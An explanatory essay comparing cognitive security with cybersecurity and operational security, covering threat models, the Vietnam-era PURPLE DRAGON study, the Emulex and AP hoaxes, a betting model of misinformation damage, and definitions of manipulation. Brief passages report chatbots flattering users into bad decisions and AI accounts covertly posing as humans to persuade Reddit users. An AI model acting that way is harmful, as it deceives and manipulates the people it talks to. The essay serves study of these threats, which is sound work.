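# Cognitive security as a threat model, compared with cybersecurity and operational security

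## Threat models, cybersecurity, operational security and cognitive security

Cognitive security means protecting people's perception, reasoning and judgment from harmful influence. The term took hold in American defence research in the 2010s. Military staffs, psychologists, computer scientists and AI researchers now use it, though not all in the same sense. The threats they have in mind include forged evidence, organised propaganda, fraud by impersonation, and chatbots that persuade or flatter people into error.

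Cognitive security takes much of its vocabulary from two older fields. Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data against unauthorised access, alteration or disruption. Operational security (OPSEC) denies adversaries the small pieces of information that would reveal plans or weaknesses. Both have decades more practice behind them than cognitive security. The three fields also overlap. Some AI models can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and an attacker who breaks into a mailbox or a news agency's account may be trying to influence what people believe when they read material from it.

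### Threat models and cybersecurity

Security work of any kind starts with a threat model, a structured account of what needs protection, from what, by which routes harm could reach it, and what its keepers do about it. Four questions are enough to produce one:

1. What needs protecting?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we doing about it?
4. Did it work?

A pharmacy that keeps its prescriptions on a computer needs to protect those records. A thief could copy them, a careless or malicious employee could change a dose, and a criminal could lock the pharmacy out of its files and demand payment. So the pharmacist sets passwords, logs every change and keeps a backup in another building. People tend to skip checking whether such protections work. The pharmacist can't be sure the backup works until somebody has restored it, and should try that on a spare machine before it is needed.

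The pharmacy's three troubles match the three properties that textbooks use to define cybersecurity. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that only people with permission can change it, so that it stays correct. Availability means that people entitled to the data can get it when they need it. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003) recount in *Cognitive Hacking* that the computer scientist Carl Landwehr, in work published in 1981, listed the matching threats as unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding of information. Engineers call such withholding "denial of service".

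Landwehr had in mind military offices, which were then replacing paper files with computers. He cautioned that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is secure until someone has said precisely what security means for that system. Designers of systems with other purposes would have to state their own requirements first.

All three of his threats depend on the word "unauthorised". An owner or administrator decides who may read and change what, and a breach is anything that violates that decision. This works well for a prescription database, but less well for a pharmacist's opinion of a new drug, which salespeople, colleagues and journals all try to change, mostly without asking permission and often for the better.

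### Operational security

OPSEC grew out of a puzzle in the air war over Vietnam. Between January and September 1966 the United States lost 228 fixed-wing aircraft on missions against North Vietnam, and officials in Washington wanted to know whether the enemy had warning of the raids. It had. The figure and the answer both come from an official history, NSA's *Purple Dragon* (1993), in a passage that the website Station HYPO quotes. (The NSA, or National Security Agency, intercepts foreign communications for the US government.)

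The American commander in the Pacific set up a small team, under the cover name PURPLE DRAGON, to find out how the warnings got through. The team found the usual security and counterintelligence programmes in place. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a monograph by the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, the office that taught the method across the government, explains that those programmes were not enough on their own because the enemy could piece together critical facts from unclassified details. According to a blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hacker History of OPSEC*, refuelling tankers took off hours before a strike and circled in predictable orbits, strikes ran to fixed schedules, and radio warnings that kept friendly aircraft away from a target also revealed its location to anyone listening.

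According to Station HYPO, American infantry near Saigon stumbled on a North Vietnamese radio-interception unit on Christmas Day 1969 and captured twelve of its eighteen members, its equipment and some 2,000 documents.

The team's method was to look at American operations as the enemy would see them. President Reagan made it government policy in 1988 with National Security Decision Directive 298. In that directive the White House pointed out that publicly available information and observable activity can reveal secret undertakings even where the rules for guarding classified material are working. It set out five steps, which the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff explain as follows:

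1. Identify the critical information, meaning the few facts that would damage the operation if an adversary had them.
2. Analyse the threats. Who are the adversaries, what does each one want to know, and what can each one collect? A terrorist may want a dignitary's movements, while a foreign intelligence service wants to know what the same person is working on.
3. Analyse the vulnerabilities. Go through the activity in order, as an outsider would observe it, and look for "indicators": actions or scraps of data that reveal something once an adversary puts them together. The easiest ones to reach are usually in support work such as budgeting, logistics and maintenance.
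4. Assess the risks. Match the weaknesses to adversaries who could use them, and weigh the likely damage against the cost of preventing it.
5. Apply countermeasures, which may be a change of routine, ordinary security measures or deception. If nothing affordable would work, the manager has to accept the damage or cancel the operation.

These steps correspond to the four questions. Critical information is what needs protecting, and the analysis of threats, vulnerabilities and risks establishes what can go wrong. The process also includes "Did it work?", because it is a cycle in which evaluation continues after the countermeasures are in place.

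The monograph also gives everyday examples of OPSEC, such as planning a surprise party or leaving a timer to switch the lights on during a holiday. The timer protects the house by giving a burglar the false belief that someone is home. Deliberate deception is a standard OPSEC tool, which the monograph lists as "deception and perception management". But OPSEC deals with the information that reaches an adversary, and none of its five steps covers protecting one's own side from an adversary's deception.

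### From semantic attacks to cognitive security

Martin Libicki, an analyst at the US National Defense University, came close to describing that problem in *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), an essay on how cheap computing would change conflict. He sorted attacks on networks into three levels. A physical attack destroys switches and cables. A syntactic attack disables the network's operating logic and makes it crash, as a virus might. A semantic attack inserts false statements into the network as if they were real. He wrote that casual observers ranked physical attacks as the most dangerous and semantic attacks as the least, but that the order might be the reverse in practice.

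Libicki's semantic attacks targeted machines. In one of his examples, fraudsters flood automated loan officers that learn from the market with invented customers, who all want their loans paid into accounts at one obscure bank. The programs classify the bank as respectable and relax their rules, and within seconds a front for arms dealers has real money. In another, a nuclear reactor shuts itself down because somebody has fed its sensors the signs of an earthquake. Libicki's *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995) states the idea most clearly, saying that a system under semantic attack appears to be working correctly while it gives answers "at variance with reality". Few such systems existed at the time, and he expected human oversight to be one safeguard, because a person would reject data that a computer had accepted.

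Elsewhere in the 1994 essay he predicted video forgeries that viewers could not tell from real footage, and a cynicism that would leave people trusting only their own circle. He did not count fooling people as a semantic attack, though. The security writer Bruce Schneier did in 2000, when he redefined semantic attacks as ones "that target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content".

*Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, written by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson at Dartmouth College around 2002, divided attacks on information systems into autonomous and cognitive ones. An autonomous attack happens entirely within the computer system and requires no action from users. For example, an intruder might exploit a flaw in an old web server, gain administrator privileges and download credit card numbers. A cognitive attack targets people and succeeds only if they change what they do.

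Their main example was a fraud. In 2000 Mark Jakob, who was 23, posted a bogus press release through Internet Wire, a distribution service. It said that the technology company Emulex would restate its earnings, that its chief executive had resigned and that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating. Business news services passed it on without checking. The shares fell from $113 to $43 before trading stopped, and more than three million were traded at the depressed prices. The price recovered almost entirely by the end of the day, but investors who had already sold did not benefit. Jakob had bet on the fall and made a profit. The computers that carried the story worked as intended.

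The Dartmouth group separated this from social engineering, in which a hacker tricks someone into giving up a password and then uses the password to attack the machine. There the deception is a step on the way to the computer. In the Emulex case the computer was a step on the way to the investors. (The group also used a horse-race betting model to study which false figures would move a gambler most.)

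Cybenko and colleagues also saw a gap in when defences apply. Computer security mainly tries to keep intruders out before they can post misinformation, and the law applies after someone has acted on it and lost money. Few defences covered the time between the posting and the decision to act on it, so they wanted new tools for that period.

Their formal definition of cognitive hacking required gaining access to a computer system in order to change a user's behaviour. They also included fraud and propaganda on the Web that involved no break-in, arguing that the Web as a whole is a system and these activities violate its norms. This test requires specifying which norms apply. They counted planting false stories to move a share price but not advertising, and conceded that the line between the two is difficult to draw. They also noted that education is a way of managing perceptions. Later definitions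 have had the same difficulty separating cognitive hacking from other forms of influence.

Rand Waltzman brought the phrase "cognitive security" into American policy debate. He wrote the policy brief *Weaponization of the Information Environment* (2015) just after running a large social media research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He used the Pentagon's definition of the information environment as the people, organisations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. He argued that this environment has a technical side and a psychosocial side, and that cybersecurity defends only the technical side. He cited two incidents, a hijacked news account and a video with a false caption, that did damage because the people behind them correctly judged what their audience was ready to believe. He proposed a Center for Cognitive Security that would bring together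 cognitive scientists, engineers, and people from marketing and political campaigns. He also complained about legal limits on the US government's access to public social media data, so he was concerned with national defence as much as with the individual's freedom of mind.

Waltzman repeated the case to senators on 27 April 2017, in testimony that appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber Enabled Information Operations* (2019). To show the difference from cybersecurity, he described a "cognitive" version of denial of service, the attack in which a flood of empty messages brings down a server. In December 2011, opponents of the Russian government planned a demonstration and shared instructions on Twitter under a hashtag named after a Moscow square. Government supporters began automatically posting rubbish under the same hashtag, at ten messages a second. The servers stayed up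 and the instructions were still there, so nobody had withheld anything by Landwehr's list, but people could no longer pick the instructions out. Twitter did not step in, because the flood broke none of its rules. Waltzman said that the flood destroyed the operation, though he gave no figures for how many people it kept away.

He now proposed a non-profit centre outside government that would do research and teaching and have no operational role. He also asked for a study of the laws that impeded operations in the information environment. By 2021 his contrast between cybersecurity and cognitive security had become commonplace. C4ISRNET's *Protecting people from disinformation requires a cognitive security proving ground* (2021) describes cybersecurity as protecting devices and networks, and cognitive security as protecting humans.

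The size of the threat is disputed. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the psychological research, points out that false and misleading material may be a small fraction of what people take in, and that researchers still disagree about whether it is effective at scale.

### Four standards for harmful influence

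A security field needs a way to tell a breach from ordinary activity. This is difficult in cognitive security because people learn most of what they know from others, and an influence that changes someone's mind may benefit them. The main current definitions rely on different standards, roughly permission, control, hazard and truth.

Permission is the standard closest to computer security. *Cognitive Security* (Ask et al., 2025) reviewed military, academic and organisational usage and proposed that cognitive security is a state of having "trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against every form of unauthorised influence or access. The assets include individual thought processes, the decision-making structures of organisations, AI systems and nervous systems, so the definition covers everything from propaganda to tampering with a brain implant. Its weakness is again the word "unauthorised".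 Someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion every evening has authorised its influence, in the normal sense of the word. If the chatbot then agrees with one bad investment idea after another, the user is worse off even though no boundary has failed. Allred and colleagues also object that definitions this general offer little to measure.

Some AI safety discussions define cognitive security more briefly, as people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions. Because this definition includes actions, it covers blackmail, where the victim may believe nothing false but still does what the blackmailer wants. It also does not require an adversary, so it covers a person who loses touch with reality over months of conversation with a chatbot that nobody designed to cause harm. But "control" is a demanding standard, since parents, teachers, friends and advertisers have shaped everyone's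 beliefs. People have some influence over what they believe and some say in what they expose themselves to, and the definition does not specify how much of either is enough.

Peggy Yin and Julie Heng direct the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, they describe cognitive security as protection against unauthorised access to, and "hazardous influence over", cognitive processes such as perception, reasoning, learning and judgment. They distinguish a process from a state. A finished document is a state, and its version history shows the process that led to it. Dropped leaflets and false broadcasts change what people see and hear, while the operations that worry Yin and Heng change how people reason about it. They argue that a victim might never notice such an attack because it targets the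 faculties needed to notice it.

The argument is plausible, but Yin and Heng's evidence for it is weak. Their main example is an experiment in which AI accounts posed as real people on a Reddit debating forum and collected more points for persuasion than nearly all human commenters. The experiment shows that machines can write persuasive comments without being detected, but not that anyone's ability to reason got worse. The definition also depends on the word "hazardous", which Yin and Heng leave to a separate technical paper to define. An advantage of the definition is that it covers slow damage to learning and judgment, which a definition based on false statements would miss. They considered the labels "cognitive liberty", "cognitive safety" and "mental privacy" but chose "security", partly because people can build and adapt these technologies with malicious intent, and partly because the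 word implies continuing attention to design, weakness and repair.

*Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive security as the degree to which people use "constructive, veridical information" in preference to other information, and so arrive at "truth-aligned judgments and decisions". Veridical means true, and "constructive" excludes truths that someone has picked in order to mislead, as when a car dealer praises a sound engine and doesn't mention the faulty brakes. By this definition, a person who believes every rumour has poor cognitive security, and so does a person who believes nothing, because that person rejects good information along with the bad.

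This definition is also the easiest of the four to test. Allred and colleagues name three things to observe: whether people can tell true claims from false ones, what they do in a task, and what they pass on to others. These can give different results, since people sometimes share a story that they have correctly judged to be false. The definition works poorly for questions without a true answer, such as which of two decent causes deserves someone's loyalty. A person who has stopped thinking and takes every opinion from a reliable AI model would also score well under it, but would do badly by the control standard.

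Other definitions vary in strictness. According to Allred and colleagues, West Point's Cognitive Security Research Lab defines cognitive security as maintaining rational decision-making under adversarial conditions, which leaves out harm without an adversary. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* defines it as a state and a process in which unwanted malign influence is "incapable of altering human cognition", a standard that no living person would meet.

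The definition at the head of this section is closest to the Stanford one and has the same gap, because it leaves "harmful" undefined. Landwehr's caution also applies here. A threat model for human reasoning must specify whose judgment it protects, on what questions, and what would count as worse judgment.

### Other meanings of the term

In cybersecurity, "cognitive security" often means AI tools, modelled on human cognition, that help defenders detect attacks on computers. COGSEC's *What is cognitive security* describes this as the usual meaning in that field. Work on these tools need not address how false stories spread.

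Other writers apply the term "cognitive security" to AI systems themselves. Allred and colleagues cite work from 2025 that emphasizes self-aware and self-learning AI. Ask and colleagues divide the field into four parts, one of which is "machine psychology", the safeguarding of cognition-like functions in AI models.

"Cognitive warfare" is a related term for influence operations that aim to shape perception and disrupt judgment in a conflict between states. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that analysts now use the term so broadly that it no longer helps anyone choose a defence, and recommends dividing it into distinct "cognitive battles", each with its own weaknesses and safeguards.

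From here on, cognitive security covers only human reasoning. AI models are relevant when people listen to them, rely on them or use them against one another, and a corrupted model matters because people believe its answers.

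## How attacks on reasoning differ from attacks on computers and secrets

A pharmacy could suffer failures of cybersecurity, operational security and cognitive security. An intruder could log in with a stolen password and change a dose. A burglar could watch the delivery van for a month and work out when the morphine arrives. The pharmacist could read a convincing but false report that a common blood-pressure drug damages the liver, and start telling patients to stop taking it.

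Only the intruder has broken into anything so far. The burglar stood in a public street, and whoever wrote the report merely published it.

| | Cybersecurity | OPSEC | Cognitive security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Computers, networks and data | Plans and weaknesses | Perception, reasoning and judgment |
| Direction of flow | Both ways across a system's boundary | Outward: what an adversary can observe | Inward: what reaches people, and how they process it |
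| What counts as a breach | Someone does what the owner's rules forbid | An adversary infers a critical fact | Disputed; roughly, an influence makes judgment worse |
| Is any access unauthorised? | Yes, by definition | Often not; the clues are in plain view | Often not; people choose what they read and whom they talk to |
| Who notices | Administrators, from logs and faults, sometimes late | Often nobody, until the adversary acts | Often other people before the victim |
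| Can someone issue a fix? | Usually: a patch or a new password | For the routine that leaked, yes; for the fact already inferred, no | No; corrections reach some people and work in part |
| How one recovers | Restore the data from a backup | Change the plan | Relearn, and repair what people did in the meantime |

OPSEC protects outgoing information, and the pharmacist can do much of it alone, for example by varying the delivery times. Cognitive security deals with incoming information, which other people produce. The pharmacist can't simply block it all to avoid false reports, because a pharmacist who read nothing would soon endanger patients. Armed forces have more practice at guarding their own systems and secrets than at protecting the public's judgment. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, Krewson (2025) describes the military as a "hard target" protected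 by information assurance, operational security and cyber defence, and civil society as exposed. She designed the concept for the alliance.

A breach is harder to define for human reasoning than for computers. Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Sam Klein, a co-founder of the organisation Public AI, point out that software has an intended function and human cognition does not. Engineers can call something an exploit because they know what the program was supposed to do. Nobody has a specification for the human mind, so it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends. Ginis and Klein add that software has owners who will pay to protect it, while human attention has none. That is a little too broad, since banks pay to train clerks whom fraudsters might fool, but they do so to protect their money and have no reason to pay to protect the same clerks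 from false claims about vaccines.

They also argue that victims are often the last to know. When money disappears the loss is obvious, but when a belief shifts, people tend to construct a justification afterwards, if they notice at all. Krewson similarly reports that at a NATO simulation event in 2023, most of the national representatives said their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. She gives no figures, and some of those who didn't feel vulnerable may have been right.

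Attacks on computers and secrets can also be discovered late. Computer intruders can go unnoticed for a long time, and American commanders in Vietnam did not know how the enemy was getting warning of their raids. But some false beliefs are corrected within minutes. How long a false belief lasts depends largely on whether anything tests it, such as a share price, a laboratory result or a phone call to the person concerned.

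The difference is clearer in repair. A software company writes a patch once, and everyone who uses the program can install it. People who hold the same false belief got it in different ways and have to give it up one at a time. Allred and colleagues describe a "continued influence effect", in which false information that stays in memory goes on affecting people's judgments after a correction. A correction also can't undo any strokes the pharmacist's patients had because they stopped taking their tablets.

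### A hijacked account and a false caption

Waltzman used two incidents from 2013, only one of which began with a break-in, to show what cybersecurity leaves out.

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. According to KQED (2013), a Californian public broadcaster, the main American share indexes lost 1 per cent within minutes, and Reuters estimated that the drop wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large companies. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered just as quickly. According to Waltzman's brief, republished by the Information Professionals Association, the fall and recovery took about five minutes in total.

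The theft of the account was ordinary hacking. American prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Assad. According to the US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, the group sent its targets deceptive emails tailored to the recipient ("spear-phishing") and used the passwords it obtained to deface websites, steal email and hijack social media accounts. The announcement does not name the news organisation, but a later Justice Department indictment lists the Associated Press among the targets. Prosecutors charged two of the men with a conspiracy that covered both parts of the attack, unauthorised access to computers and a hoax about a terrorist attack. The FBI believed that both men were in Syria.

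Each half of the attack has its own defence. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* recommends two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, to keep thieves out of such accounts. It also describes signs readers could have noticed once the message was posted. The message had a stray capital letter and used the president's first name, both unlike the agency's normal style, and no independent source had the story.

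It is hard to know how many people the message fooled. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that programs which read news and tweets, and trade on them in fractions of a second, accounted for more than half of daily share trading. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on such systems, said that many of them simply counted positive and negative words. A program that sells because "explosions" is a negative word has no belief about the White House. The incident is often cited as an attack on human judgment, but it was also partly a semantic attack on machines, of the kind Libicki had imagined in 1994.

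The Indian incident involved no intrusion. In September 2013, during fighting between Hindus and Muslims around Muzaffarnagar in northern India, a video of a mob beating two men to death spread online. Its caption identified the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslims. The killing was real, but investigators found that the footage was old and came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. Waltzman wrote that the attack took no technical skill, only an understanding of the right time and place to post the video. *A dangerous trend* (Haq, 2013) reported that the video had spread the violence to new areas. The riots killed more than 60 people and displaced 40,000, according to ThePrint's *Court accepts SIT closure report against BJP's Sangeet Som*. Waltzman wrote that it took 13,000 troops to put them down.

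He does not mention that a real lynching had also taken place in the area. Governance Now's *Muzaffarnagar riots* recounts that local Muslim residents had caught and killed two men, and that images of their deaths allegedly circulated too. The caption thus attached foreign footage to a real event. Nobody can say how much of the violence would have followed from the real killing alone, so the death toll does not measure the effect of the video.

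The two incidents also ended differently. The Associated Press could recover its account, and the White House could settle whether the president was hurt. In Muzaffarnagar there was no stolen account to recover. The authorities had the video blocked on YouTube, but Governance Now reports that they could not stop it from spreading on WhatsApp, and it also circulated on CDs. Investigators asked Facebook who had uploaded it, but Facebook did not supply the names. According to ThePrint, police had opened a case against a state legislator and about 200 people who had "liked" the video. A special investigation team found no evidence against the legislator, and a court accepted its report closing the case.

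### What a false belief costs

Cybenko and colleagues at Dartmouth distinguished between autonomous and cognitive attacks. Under that distinction, the video was entirely a cognitive attack. The theft of the news agency's password was social engineering, and the false message was a cognitive attack that used the stolen account.

The Dartmouth group also separated covert cognitive attacks, which plant misinformation, from overt ones, which attackers make no attempt to conceal. The Syrian Electronic Army allegedly tried both. Later in 2013 it took control of a US Marine Corps recruiting website and posted an appeal to marines to refuse their orders. This attack was overt, since few marines can have mistaken the appeal for the Corps's own view.

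To analyse how a false belief leads to a bad decision, Cybenko and colleagues borrowed a model from information theory in which a gambler bets on a long series of horse races. Horse *i* wins with probability pᵢ and pays oᵢ dollars for every dollar bet on it. The gambler divides all the available money among the horses, putting a share bᵢ on each. The average rate at which the gambler's wealth grows is then

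W = Σ pᵢ log₂(bᵢoᵢ)

W is the number of doublings per race. If W is 1, the money typically doubles each race. If it is 0, the money stays level, and if it is negative, the money shrinks. A gambler does best by betting in proportion to the true chances, so that b = p.

Take two horses, A and B, which both pay two dollars for one. A really wins six races in ten. A gambler who knows this puts 60 per cent of the money on A and 40 per cent on B:

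W = 0.6 log₂(1.2) + 0.4 log₂(0.8) = 0.029

Since 2 to the power of 0.029 is about 1.02, the money grows by about 2 per cent a race.

Now suppose that somebody convinces the gambler that A wins eight races in ten. The gambler follows the same sensible rule and puts 80 per cent on A. The horses run exactly as before:

W = 0.6 log₂(1.6) + 0.4 log₂(0.4) = −0.122

The misled gambler's money now shrinks by about 8 per cent a race. After ten races the well-informed gambler has typically gained 22 per cent, and the misled one has lost more than half. Nobody has touched the gambler's account or the odds board. None of Landwehr's three threats (disclosure, modification and withholding of information) has occurred in any computer.

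The gap between the two values of W is 0.151 bits. Information theorists call this quantity the relative entropy of the true chances p and the believed chances q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It comes from subtracting one W from the other. The odds appear in both and cancel, so the damage depends only on how far the belief is from the truth. Relative entropy is zero when the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise, so no bet can beat b = p.

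The misled gambler expects growth of about 21 per cent a race, because the formula gives a W of 0.278 when the false 0.8 replaces the true chance. Cybenko and colleagues were interested in this illusion because it can draw in someone who would otherwise not have bet. They worked out how fast the apparent W rises as each figure changes. In their example, with one horse's payout fixed at 3, the other horse's payout had the most effect, especially when that horse was more likely to win. They then applied the model to the Emulex fraud of 2000, treating a rise and a fall in the share price as the two horses.

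The same 0.151 bits determines how quickly the gambler can discover the mistake, because each race provides that much evidence, on average, for the true figure over the false one. Suppose the gambler starts out undecided between 0.8 and 0.6, bets as if the figure were 0.8, and wants odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 0.6 before switching. That takes about 29 races on average, by which time more than nine-tenths of the money has typically gone. Investors who sold Emulex on the false news had no such series of results to learn from.

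Few people bet by formula, and many beliefs have no true probability to measure them against. The model also can't identify an attack, because it measures only damage and gives the same loss whether a swindler supplied the figure of 0.8 or the gambler misread the racing page.

### Where persuasion ends and a breach begins

Researchers who study persuasion by AI have to decide what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. The report notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. The criteria usually proposed are whether the influence involves falsehood, hides its source, bypasses the person's reasoning, or leaves them less able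 to correct themselves.

Falsehood is the easiest criterion to check. It covers the Emulex press release and the caption in Muzaffarnagar, but not the car dealer who keeps quiet about the faulty brakes. It also misses true information used as a weapon, which psychologists call "malinformation" and which Allred and colleagues note remains understudied. Other attacks assert very little, like the flood of junk posts that buried a Moscow protest hashtag in 2011, which nobody needed to believe. In Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026), the behavioural researcher Alessia Dorigoni argues that many operations aim to cause hesitation and delay rather than to persuade, and that people can steer a choice by making it slow or confusing. The criterion also includes honest mistakes, such as a reporter getting a figure wrong, which a newspaper can deal with in its corrections column.

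Concealment is a better test for some of these cases. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with chatbots, says that manipulation serves an undisclosed objective which the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. A persuader argues openly for a position that the listener can weigh. The false White House message counts as manipulation on this test, since it worked only because readers thought it came from the news agency. An ordinary advertisement does not, because everyone knows its purpose. But people also conceal things for acceptable reasons. A whistle-blower may have good reason to stay anonymous, and friends planning a surprise party lie about their evening. Some manipulation is also open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples of tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, in which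 a man called Irving nags his friend Tonya to do something or makes it clear that he will sulk if she refuses, and Tonya knows who is pressuring her and why.

A third group of definitions is based on how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can offer reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past deliberate scrutiny. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly holds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny.

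The Emulex fraud is a difficult case for this view. Investors who believed the press release had strong reasons to sell. Jakob did not need to bypass their reasoning, because he had given them false premises. The misled gambler's arithmetic was also correct. And a fire alarm gets people out of a building before they have deliberated, yet they are usually grateful for it. Krewson attributes 85 to 90 per cent of human thinking to emotion, instinct and unconscious processes, though she admits that the figures are debated. If she is even roughly right, most ordinary conversation would fail this standard.

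Irving could also use gaslighting, a subtler tactic on the encyclopedia's list, to make Tonya doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice. This does a different kind of harm. Some of his advice may be good, but she can no longer tell when it is bad. Yin and Heng are referring to this ability to detect errors when they compare debate, meditation and psychotherapy to checksums, the short codes that let a computer detect a corrupted file. In the betting example, a gambler with a wrong figure can learn from the results unless he has come to believe that the published results are fake, in which case he will go on losing.

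This standard explains why slow influence from a trusted adviser can be worse than a spectacular hoax. It also covers people whose judgment weakens without any attacker. Its drawback is that it doesn't count hoaxes like the false White House message, which left traders as able to correct themselves as before. Prices recovered within minutes. The standard also needs a limit, because people rely on doctors and pilots every day without harm. Reliance becomes dangerous when someone can no longer tell whether the adviser deserves it, and researchers would probably have to follow people for months to see this.

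Philosophers have not found a single test for manipulation either. *Interpersonal Manipulation* reports that counterexamples "crippled" the theories based on hidden influence, bypassed rationality and subverted autonomy. It argues that the most influential account also fails. That account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *The Hidden Puppet Master* instead treats concealment, the exploitation of weaknesses and personal targeting as features of manipulation that need not all be present.

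A security field may be able to manage without a definition that satisfies philosophers. Two questions sort most of these cases:

1. Would the influence still have worked if the target had known who was behind it, what they wanted and what they had left out?
2. Can the target still find out about a mistake and change course?

Full knowledge would have defeated the Emulex release, the false White House message, the car dealer's patter and probably much of the caption's effect. A sound argument or a fire alarm would still work. Gaslighting fails both tests. Nagging passes both, which seems right for a security field, since it is unpleasant but leaves Tonya's judgment intact. The Moscow flood doesn't fit these tests, because knowing who had posted the rubbish would not have helped anyone find the instructions buried under it. Attacks that exhaust people's attention therefore need a separate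 rule.

### Is it really a separate field?

Security staff have dealt with deceived people for decades under the name of social engineering, and some see cognitive security as part of their existing job. An article in Infosecurity Magazine divides information security into cybersecurity, physical security and cognitive security. It compares people to network endpoints, communities to networks and harmful narratives to malware. The comparison is useful up to a point, since analysts can catalogue the techniques of influence campaigns much as they do those of computer intruders. But the article defines information security as protection from unauthorised access, modification or use, and whoever posted the video of the lynching did not need unauthorised access to anything. Similarly, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) argues that access controls cannot guarantee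 an AI system's decisions when an adversary manipulates its output through legitimate channels.

Cybersecurity can also prevent harm after a person has been deceived, which is hard to do in cognitive security. If an employee of a news agency types a password into a fraudulent page, two-factor login can still keep the thief out, without the employee having to get better at spotting fraud. A similar safeguard cannot protect a reader who believes a false news story, because the false belief is already the harm.

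The two fields overlap most in fraud. Ginis and Klein cite the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video conference in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake. This was both social engineering and a cognitive attack in the Dartmouth sense. Requiring a second person to confirm large payments through a separate channel would help however the attack is classified.

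Military writers disagree about whether "cognitive warfare" is just a new name for psychological operations, the long-established use of leaflets, rumours and broadcasts. Krewson concedes that cognitive warfare is not new, and counts psychological operations among its tools. She argues that the pace, the reach of technology into daily life and the understanding of the brain have changed. She imagines an attacker who reads data from a victim's smartwatch and sends messages at moments of stress or fatigue. But this is a forecast, and it describes something propagandists already do, only with better timing.

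Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026) makes the bolder claim that cognitive warfare has biological and social dimensions as well as a psychological one. The biological dimension includes drugs that affect mood or judgment and directed energy that disrupts brain function. Including these clearly distinguishes cognitive warfare from leafleting, but it also puts poisons and propaganda in one category, although a defence against one would be useless against the other. Yin and Heng draw a more promising distinction between changing what people see and changing how they reason about it, but they have not shown that any operation has changed how people reason.

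The critics are largely right about cognitive warfare, but their point applies less to cognitive security, which names a defence. Even though propaganda is very old, it does not follow that anyone had the job of protecting the pharmacist from it.

In *The Black Box Problem in Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Kyuichi Miyazaki, a psychologist at the Japan Air Self-Defense Force's Air and Space Studies Institute, argues that analysts can observe what goes into people, such as messages and rumours, and what comes out, such as protests, votes and delays, but must infer the attention, belief and trust in between. Psychological, information and cognitive warfare all fit this description, so the word "cognitive" does not mark a separate kind of attack. It can also lead to circular explanations. An analyst who explains people's distrust of an institution by saying that an enemy has degraded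 their trust has only described the distrust again. Miyazaki wants analysts to specify the input, the output, the mental process that supposedly connects them and the evidence for the connection, including the other explanations they have ruled out.

Krewson's leading example does badly by this standard. After the chemical attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Russian media and diplomats suggested that somebody had staged it. The United States then backed away from air strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. Krewson presents this as a success for the Russian campaign. She describes the campaign and the American decision but gives no evidence that doubts about the facts changed any official's mind, and governments can have other reasons not to launch air strikes. Waltzman's two examples do only somewhat better. The timing of the fall in share prices ties it closely to the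 false message, but the programs that counted words could also explain part of the fall. Similarly, the real lynching could explain part of the violence in Muzaffarnagar.

Damage to judgment can still be measured. The gambler's loss of 0.151 bits a race, for example, is calculated entirely from bets and results. Experimenters can also show a message to randomly chosen people, then compare the accuracy of their answers with that of people who didn't see it. But analysts cannot conclude from a bad outcome alone that an enemy has captured people's attention or altered their reasoning.

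Cognitive security therefore has a subject of its own, though a smaller one than its advocates tend to claim. It shares many routes of attack with cybersecurity, since a stolen account helps an attacker be believed. It differs in that people can be badly misled without anyone exceeding their permissions, and their judgment can't be restored from a backup. The case for treating it as a separate subject is most convincing for beliefs that somebody can check. On questions of loyalty or taste, no later result settles the matter, so it may be impossible to establish that anyone was misled.

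## How AI systems change minds in conversation

A chatbot that argues for a position may be a legitimate persuader or a tool in a covert attack, depending on whether its user knows its purpose and can check its claims. In both cases, researchers can measure how much it changes people's opinions. They ask participants for an opinion, randomly assign them to talk with one of two models, and then ask again. One model has instructions to change the participant's opinion, and the other chats about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

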